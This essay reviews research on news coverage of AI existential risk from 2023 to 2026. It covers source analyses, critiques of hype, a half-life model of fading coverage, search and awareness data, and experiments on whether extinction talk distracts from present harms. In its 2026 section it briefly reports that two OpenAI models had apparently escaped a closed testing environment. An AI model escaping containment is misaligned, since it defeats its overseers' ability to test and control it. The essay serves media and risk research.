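The only study of sources specifically in coverage of existential risk in spring 2023 is a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, searched a newspaper database for UK articles published between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023. She found 423 and kept the 196 relevant ones. These came from 33 newspapers, which together published just over one relevant article a day on average. Her weekly chart of the 423 articles peaks in May, although her period includes only the first day of coverage of the extinction statement. She defines existential risk broadly enough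 to include autonomous weapons, and most of the 196 articles mentioned it only in passing.

Horváthová reports that Musk, Altman and Hinton dominated the discussion. That conclusion rests on a close reading of five articles:

- A Daily Mail feature published on 29 March cites Musk and Steve Wozniak and drops the names of Altman and Bill Gates.
- An opinion piece in The Guardian, by the novelist Stephen Marche, calls talk of human extinction silly.
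- An article in The Times, by Shadbolt and the philosopher John Tasioulas, proposes six ways to contain AI.
- An analysis in The Herald, a Scottish paper, passes on Altman's call for regulation.
- The Independent's report on the extinction statement names Altman, Hinton, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

Horváthová chose the five articles to cover different kinds of newspaper and different points of view. That is sensible for studying language, but nobody can calculate from them how often the other 191 articles quoted Musk, and she doesn't give that figure. A novelist and two Oxford professors wrote two of the five, and Zai and colleagues' rules would count these writers as the main speakers in their own articles. Her observation that all five refer only to male sources from rich countries is better supported, and it fits the earlier study of AI experts, in which 6 per cent were women.

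She also wrongly credits Bostrom with founding the Future of Life Institute. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a separate organisation in Oxford. The names of these institutes are easy to confuse, so a list of them would help anyone assigning sources to groups.

*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) studies coverage in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Its subtitle mentions an analysis of quoted sources, but the abstract gives no breakdown of them. The abstract reports that the two newspapers wrote most often about the effects of generative AI on society and the economy, and that they more often held society than individuals responsible for ethical problems. It also gives no dates for the sample, so it is not evidence of a shift in who was quoted in the spring of 2023.

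Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from a later period, January to March 2024. In the sample, 67 per cent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies, as did 61 per cent of those mentioned. Only 3.5 per cent of those mentioned came from civil society. Barakat also noticed that reporters called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

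Her figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. The first row of this table comes from a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, which Horváthová cites.

| Period | Outlets | What the researchers counted | Share from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2018 | UK news outlets | Different sources cited | 33% |
| November 2020 to November 2022 | Eight newspapers in four countries | Interpretations by anyone except journalists | 36% |
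| January to March 2024 | The New York Times | People quoted | 67% |

The second and third rows cover different outlets and count different things, so the apparent doubling of the companies' share between them, which coincides with the surge, may not be a real rise. The New York Times may have relied on company sources just as heavily in 2021. Even if the rise was real, it could have come from stories about products rather than warnings of extinction. The table has no row for the spring of 2023 because nobody has published a comparable figure for it.

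### Who should have been quoted

Critics of the coverage disagreed about what was wrong with it. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, called the warnings self-serving hype that hides the harm AI is already doing. On this view, companies gain when newspapers describe their products as powerful enough to end the world. In The Guardian, Marche similarly described talk of doom as a form of advertising. In a letter to the Financial Times that Horváthová quotes, Lewis Liu accused the leading AI companies of both shouting "fire" and turning up with the fire engine.

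Some research supports part of this complaint. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from earlier studies that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Dandurand and colleagues go further, saying that coverage of the pause letter overshadowed racism, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. Their data end in 2021, so they had not measured this, though it may be true.

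The charge of self-interest is most plausible for the executives who signed the extinction statement. The statement made their technology sound extraordinarily powerful and called for no specific action from them. The charge is less plausible for the pause letter, because it called on companies to stop some of their most valuable work and few people from the leading companies signed it. Musk is an exception, since he was planning a rival to ChatGPT and might have gained from a pause.

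It is harder still to apply to academics such as Russell, Bengio and Andrew Barto, who signed both documents. Dandurand and colleagues reply that AI professors are not neutral either, since many are also entrepreneurs or divide their time between public laboratories and large technology companies. They add that the letter also promoted "responsible AI", a label they consider mostly marketing. This is a fair reason for reporters to disclose a professor's business interests, but it is a less convincing explanation of the warnings, because a vested interest that might have led Bengio to promote AI can't so easily explain why he then asked for a halt.

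The signatories gave other reasons. Bengio warned that AI could destabilise democracy and the world order, a fear closer to the concerns of the letter's critics than to extinction. Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely. Leaving a job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement because it means giving up more, though people can still be wrong about their own motives or conceal them.

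Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, had almost the opposite complaint from DAIR's. She says reporters overlooked the movement behind the warnings and its funding. At least one news outlet, Canada's The Logic, did investigate later. Its *Doom Inc* connects the headlines about AI risk with a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade lawmakers and the public, and names the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety as examples.

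Horváthová's five articles fit this criticism. All mention people or institutions that she links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. None mentions the movement. However, she links people to it very loosely, and even calls Altman a prominent member.

The journalists interviewed in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* suggest a simpler reason for the coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that news is "inherently negative" and that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. Another journalist said fierce competition discourages reporters from going into depth. If they are right, frightening predictions would have been widely covered even without help from companies or campaigners.

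Counting the sources quoted could show whether company executives supplied more of the warnings in May than in February, and whether journalists quoted DAIR's researchers less often than the people those researchers were criticising. Reading the same articles would show how many discussed present harms alongside extinction. If most did, the claim that one subject crowded out the other would look weaker, at least within those articles.

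However, no count can show what share critics ought to have had. One possible standard is expert opinion. In the 2022 survey that Fortune cited, nearly half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so an editor might aim for a similar balance among the researchers a newspaper quotes. But many of the harms that worry DAIR affect workers and minorities, and a reporter could reasonably think those people should be quoted whatever AI researchers believe.

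Weiss-Blatt's complaint is easier to test because it concerns something that reporters either wrote or left out. A researcher could take every story that quotes someone from the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety and record whether it says who funds that organization, then check whether stories that quote Altman say that he runs an AI company. If nearly all the stories about Altman disclosed his interest and hardly any of the others mentioned funding, she would be right about the omission. That would not show that the money had changed anyone's opinion.

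## How quickly the surge faded

Nobody seems to have published a half-life for existential-risk coverage in 2023, or the daily counts needed to calculate one. Counts of related subjects suggest that general television news had largely stopped covering ChatGPT by early July, while business channels and online news kept covering AI. In Spain, at least, mentions of threats to humanity were higher in November than in May. Surveys show no matching fall in the number of people who see AI as a threat to human survival.

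### Calculating a half-life

The half-life is the time in which excess coverage falls by half. A simple model of a fading surge is

N(t) = B + (P − B) × 2^(−t/h)

where N(t) is the number of stories per day t days after the peak, P is the number at the peak, B is the baseline and h is the half-life in days. Only the excess above the baseline shrinks. After one half-life half of it is left, after two a quarter, and the total settles towards B instead of zero. Solving for the half-life gives

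h = t ÷ log₂[(P − B) ÷ (N(t) − B)]

In a hypothetical example, newspapers publish 400 existential-risk stories on the peak day and 120 a week later. If the baseline is 50 stories a day, the excess has fallen to one-fifth, from 350 to 70, so its half-life is 7 ÷ log₂(5) = 3.0 days. If the baseline is 10, the same counts give a half-life of 3.8 days.

| Baseline (stories a day) | Excess at the peak | Excess a week later | Half-life |
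|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | 110 | 3.8 days |
| 50 | 350 | 70 | 3.0 days |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 1.8 days |

A higher baseline makes the surge appear to fade faster, because more of the remaining coverage counts as normal. The effect is strongest when the baseline is close to the later story count. For the extinction statement, a baseline from late May 2023 would be higher than one from February, so two researchers who chose different baselines could use the same stories and disagree about whether the statement dropped out of the news in two days or four.

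A third count helps to settle the baseline. On day 14 of the example, the model predicts 64 stories if the baseline is 50, but only 41 if it is 10. With three equally spaced counts, N₀, N₁ and N₂, the excess must shrink by the same factor each time, so

(N₁ − B)² = (N₀ − B)(N₂ − B)

and therefore

B = (N₀N₂ − N₁²) ÷ (N₀ + N₂ − 2N₁)

Counts of 400, 120 and 64 give a baseline of 50, but counts vary by chance, and the third could easily have been 56 or 72. A count of 56 would put the baseline at 37 and the half-life at 3.3 days, while 72 would put them at 62 and 2.8 days. The half-life estimate is therefore more stable than the baseline estimate. Taking the counts seven days apart avoids comparing different days of the week.

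The model assumes that coverage returns to its old level, but it may settle at a higher one. Before the surge, the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied probably ran no more than ten existential-risk stories a year. If the same papers had settled at one a week by the autumn of 2023, the surge would have been over, but ordinary coverage would have been about five times its former level. A researcher who kept the old baseline would mistake this higher level for a surge that was fading very slowly. It is better to estimate the later level separately and report both.

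### When a new event restarts the count

A second event can make the first seem to fade more slowly than it did. In the example with a baseline of 50 and a half-life of three days, if another event adds 200 stories on day 14, coverage falls to about 93 stories by day 21. Nearly all of the excess over the baseline then comes from the second event. Comparing day 21 with the original peak would give a half-life of 6.9 days, more than twice the true figure.

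The remedy is to give each event its own term:

N(t) = B + A₁ × 2^(−(t − t₁)/h₁) + A₂ × 2^(−(t − t₂)/h₂) + …

Here A₁ is the number of stories that the first event adds on its first day, t₁ is that day and h₁ is the event's own half-life. Each term starts on the day of its event.

How well the fading can be measured depends on the gaps between the events of 2023. Hinton's interview came 33 days after the first reports of the pause letter, but the Clifford stories came only six days after the extinction statement. With a half-life of three days, less than a thousandth of the letter's initial excess coverage would have remained on 1 May, but a quarter of the statement's would have remained on 5 June. With a half-life of ten days, the figures would be about 10 per cent and 66 per cent. The pause letter therefore offers the best chance to measure how coverage faded, although Yudkowsky's article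 appeared on the same day, so a single term in the model would have to cover both.

### News coverage after June 2023

The earliest sign of a decline comes from television. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News*, from early July 2023, charts weekly mentions of the company and its chatbot. Mentions surged in January and February, fell, rose again in May and then fell again. The general news channels had largely dropped the subject by July. Bloomberg and CNBC still mentioned it often, but Fox Business did not.

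Part of this decline was a change of vocabulary. As reporters wrote less about OpenAI, business channels and online news more often used "generative AI" and "large language models", broader terms for the technology behind ChatGPT. According to the GDELT Project's *Generative AI Coverage Steady In Business Press But Fall In Search Interest*, mentions of these terms on business channels surged in April 2023 and levelled off in July. General news channels hardly used them. Searching only for "ChatGPT" would therefore suggest that business journalists had lost interest in AI, when they had mostly switched terms.

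Neither chart measures stories about existential risk. Nor does the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024), which found in April 2024 that the company had largely disappeared from the channels. By then, warnings about extinction could have increased while mentions of OpenAI fell.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger collection, with 24,827 English-language articles about large language models published up to 18 November 2023. It sorts them into ten topics. The topic closest to existential risk, "regulation and security", had 4,031 articles, but it also covers phishing, data protection and European law. Coverage of this topic surged in the week of 7 May.

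Xian and colleagues suggest that a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May may have caused the surge. Hinton's departure is another possible cause. They date all the weekly peaks they mention to Sundays, and some common data software labels a week by the Sunday it ends on. If they used that convention, the week of the surge ran from 1 to 7 May and began with Hinton's interview. Their other peaks fit this reading. For example, they connect a February peak with Google's and Microsoft's announcements of 6 and 7 February, and a week ending on 12 February would include both.

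They name no later surge in the topic, although their data cover Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. This is only weak evidence that any rebound was small, since they discuss just a few peaks as examples. OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November, one day before the data end, so the data could not have captured the crisis that followed. They offer their dataset on request, and anyone with it could apply the half-life formula to weekly counts from May to October.

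Only the Spanish study by García-Orosa and colleagues gives figures for something close to existential risk in both the spring and November. The number of AI articles in its six outlets fell by 30 per cent from May to June. At the usual rate of about ten mentions of threats to humanity per 100 articles, there would have been about 22 mentions in June, compared with 31 in May and 42 in November.

So coverage in these outlets did rebound, but a monthly total can't show how much of November's coverage came from the summit and how much from the OpenAI crisis, which began 15 days after the summit ended. Their subjects suggest that existential risk came up in a larger share of the AI stories prompted by the summit. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk. Lichtenberg later wrote in Fortune that the OpenAI crisis, by contrast, looked to much of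 the public like an internal company affair. Reporters could write at length about who would run OpenAI without mentioning human survival. The White House had also issued an executive order on AI at the end of October, so even the days just before the summit are a poor baseline for measuring its effect.

Annual totals show that 2023 was an exceptional year, but not when during the year the coverage appeared. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes a search of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post for "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic" from 1980 to 2023. After removing articles centred on religion and entertainment, the researchers had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. In 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear concerns. The search could count an article that mentioned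 AI and an apocalypse in separate paragraphs, and it would miss the many people who warn of extinction without using either search term.

The Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues collected stop a week before the Bletchley summit. Because their chart is cumulative, a loss of interest would appear only as a flatter line, and pieces on long-term risk were so rare that a flat stretch of several months would be normal even if interest had held steady.

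### Why the later percentages don't give a later level

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, published in 2025, combines news from January 2022 to October 2024. That period includes more than a year before the surge, the surge itself and 16 months after it, so the paper's figures for existential risks, 6.7 per cent in North America and 9.0 per cent in Europe, do not show the level to which coverage settled.

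The combined figure for all regions is 7.24 per cent, which is consistent with either a 2023 surge that faded or no surge in the share of articles mentioning existential risks. The share could have stayed at that level throughout. It could also have risen from 5 to 20 per cent in the spring of 2023 and then fallen back to 5, if that spring accounted for 15 per cent of the articles (0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 5 = 7.25).

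The percentages are shares of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, not of all 42,853 articles about AI. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risks, or 2.8 per cent of the full collection. This figure is the better one to compare with other measures of existential risk's share of AI coverage, though it leaves out articles behind paywalls.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same team, covers the same months but has no separate category for existential risk. It puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. This category appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles about harms. Within this category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on AI systems that lacked capability or robustness. A rise in the category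 could come from more warnings about human survival or from more complaints about unreliable products.

Both projects began with daily lists of articles from the GDELT Project. If the researchers kept the dates, they could use their existing labels to calculate the existential share for each month. Doing this for the first collection would show the rise and fall in 27 countries, and is probably the quickest way to fill the largest gap in the evidence.

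### What people searched for

Search interest, Google's relative index of how often people look something up, can fall while newspaper coverage continues, or the reverse. The GDELT Project noted that business television coverage of generative AI was steady when American searches for the term had begun to decline. A half-life calculated from searches therefore measures how quickly public curiosity faded, not news coverage.

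An analysis of Google data from January 2022 to late 2023 found that interest in existential risk, and in the people who warn about it, fell back after the spring, while interest in most of the present harms it examined grew. The author used a simple causal model to test whether the attention to extinction had drawn people away from those harms.

In the model, general interest in AI can increase interest both in existential risk and in a present harm such as copyright infringement. Interest in existential risk can also affect interest in the harm directly. As an equation, this is roughly

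interest in the harm = a × interest in existential risk + b × interest in AI + other causes

with each kind of interest measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much it normally varies. A negative value of a would mean that extinction distracts people from the harm. The last column of the table compares the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge with the months after the surge.

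| Search topic | Estimated effect, a (95% interval) | Change in interest after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to +0.30) | −0.5 |

The two negative effects are small, and interest in both topics grew strongly anyway. But the estimates are valid only if the other causes of interest in a harm are unrelated to the other causes of interest in existential risk. The author admits that this is probably false. In the summer of 2023, for example, writers were suing AI companies over the use of their books just as interest in existential risk was fading. That timing would produce a negative estimate for copyright even if existential risk had not distracted anyone from it.

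Another odd result is that the estimated effect on searches for Emily Bender, who ridiculed the warnings, is 0.4, while the effect on searches for Yudkowsky, who gave some of the starkest warnings, is only 0.1. Journalists may have led readers to search for the critics by quoting them in stories about extinction, but it is just as possible that the estimates reflect something else. The fall in interest after the spring is a more reliable finding than any of the estimated effects, because it doesn't depend on the model.

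*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict even that finding. It reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The two results can both be true because Google's index has no fixed unit. When someone compares several terms, Google sets the highest point on the chart to 100 and scales the rest to match. A rise in searches for "AI extinction" from 1 to 4 would look flat on a chart where another term reached 100, but it would look like a dramatic peak if plotted in standard deviations. People who had just read about Hinton might also have searched for his name, or asked whether AI would kill them, without typing the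 exact phrase.

Trippenbach and colleagues use the search data to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk performed worst of the themes. The low search volume is consistent with that advice, but it doesn't measure how much people read about extinction or whether they believed what they read.

The shape of a search curve can reveal a fault in the data. Interest in a news event normally fades gradually, as in the half-life model, but the 2025 jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" ended overnight after eight weeks. One LessWrong participant suggested that a six-week public consultation caused the jump, but the consultation would have ended about two weeks before the drop. Researchers can check for a fault by comparing searches for the term with searches for an unrelated one and with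 the number of news stories on the same days. If the search index moves but the number of stories doesn't, or if unrelated terms jump on the same date, the cause is probably in the measurement.

### Awareness after the headlines

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public awareness of existential risks, began measuring that awareness in December 2022. It asks Americans on Prolific, a website that pays research participants, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. Otto, who reported the latest results for the group, gives the following figures from surveys of about 300 people each. The ranges account only for sampling error.

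| Survey | Share naming AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4–10% |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8–16% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% |
| Most recent | 24% | 19–29% |

The rise from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent between the two surveys was a growth of 78 per cent. The Existential Risk Observatory's report on the second survey describes it as "a growth of 178 percent", but the later figure is 178 per cent of the earlier one. The survey followed the pause letter but came before Hinton's interview and the extinction statement. The group thought coverage of ChatGPT might explain the increase.

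The following year included Hinton's departure, the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and the crisis at OpenAI, yet awareness rose by only about three points, which could easily be chance. The larger increase came after April 2024, the opposite of what one would expect if news coverage alone determined awareness. However, there was no survey in the summer of 2023, so awareness might have reached 20 per cent in June and slipped back to 15 by the next April, or it might have barely moved. The surveys do suggest that awareness had not returned to its December 2022 level a year after the surge.

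Otto calls the method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some answers contradict each other. People who take paid surveys online may also follow technology more closely than the average American. This bias would affect the trend less than the level, as long as the same kind of people keep signing up.

Open questions also produce much lower figures than direct ones. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people have consistently said they are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people evidently agree that the danger is worrying when a pollster mentions it but don't think of it themselves.

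News stories can make people more aware of the risk, at least for a few minutes. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of seven articles and videos to 50 people and asked them about extinction before and after. The share who became more aware was 52 per cent for an Economist item and 48 per cent for Yudkowsky's article in Time, but only around 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. The follow-up questions came immediately after the item, so the survey couldn't show whether people still remembered the danger a week later. No published study seems to have measured how quickly the effect on readers fades, which may differ from how quickly newspapers drop the subject.

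### Did extinction push out other worries?

Critics such as the DAIR researchers feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this, with 10,800 people in total. All three ran in the United States, in February, May and June 2024, and the May experiment also ran in Britain.

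Participants were assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

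The extinction headlines had a modest effect on beliefs about extinction. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. For immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, the results were mixed:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
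|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant after correction) |
| How likely they were (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant after correction) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| How much they would matter (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline after correction) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The correction accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, some of which would appear true by chance. Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. Participants in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

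This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about present harms. But the critics' claim was broader. Editors have limited space and lawmakers have limited time, so either could neglect discrimination to focus on extinction risk even if the public remained worried about both. The experiments also took place about a year after the surge, so many people in the control group had presumably heard the warnings already. If the 2023 coverage had changed people's concerns about present harms, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups could not reveal the change.

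### The waves of 2024 to 2026

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of the movement behind the warnings, puts the peak later than spring 2023. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), published that December, she wrote that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down" during the year. Her main examples are the veto of a Californian AI safety bill, SB-1047, and second thoughts about the European Union's AI Act. These examples concern political support for regulation, which can fall while news coverage grows. She gives no count of stories, and her judgement that the panic had passed suited her argument.

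Less than a year later, Howard Kurtz of Fox News asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI". *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025) began with a New York Times column headlined "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", in which Bengio worried that an AI might design a pathogen to eliminate humanity. "Suddenly" implies that there had been a lull. Kurtz's column alone can't establish either the lull or the new wave, but it shows that a journalist who covers the media thought the alarm was new.

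The warnings of 2026 came closer together. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that they did so after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. In September came Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Lichtenberg compares his post on X with those of two researchers who had left AI companies over safety before him:

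| Date | Resignation | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | over 100 million within days |

These figures at least share a unit, but they do not show steady growth. Sharma, who said that "the world is in peril", reached far fewer people than Leike had almost two years earlier. Coxon reached about 16 times as many people as Leike with a message that Lichtenberg considers very similar.

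Lichtenberg's explanation is that the audience had changed. When Hinton left Google, most people were still amazed by ChatGPT and there was no public backlash for his warning to add to. By September 2026 the companies were unpopular for another reason, their data centres. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said building them so rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. In several trackers, opinion turned in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. The explanation fits the timing, but it rests on a handful of cases, and Coxon also had public support from colleagues at Anthropic.

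Politicians reacted faster as well. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Reactions like these are also news, so each adds a new term to the half-life formula. Coverage may last longer when politicians respond than when the original warning is the only news, even if interest in each event fades just as quickly.

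The spring of 2023 is better described as the first large wave of news about a recurring subject than as an isolated peak. The Spanish figures had already passed their May level by November of the same year, and major warnings returned in 2025 and 2026. The intervals between warnings also seem to be getting shorter. In Lichtenberg's list of resignations and joint statements, Leike comes 12 months after Hinton, Sharma 21 months after Leike, the employees' letter five months after Sharma, and Coxon two months after the letter.

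It is still unknown whether the 2026 wave was bigger in the news, because views on X don't measure news coverage. To find out, a researcher could run the same search string in the same outlets for two 69-day periods, one from 29 March to 5 June 2023 and the other beginning with the employees' letter. The comparison needs both the number of existential-risk stories and their share of AI coverage, because the number could have doubled while the share fell.
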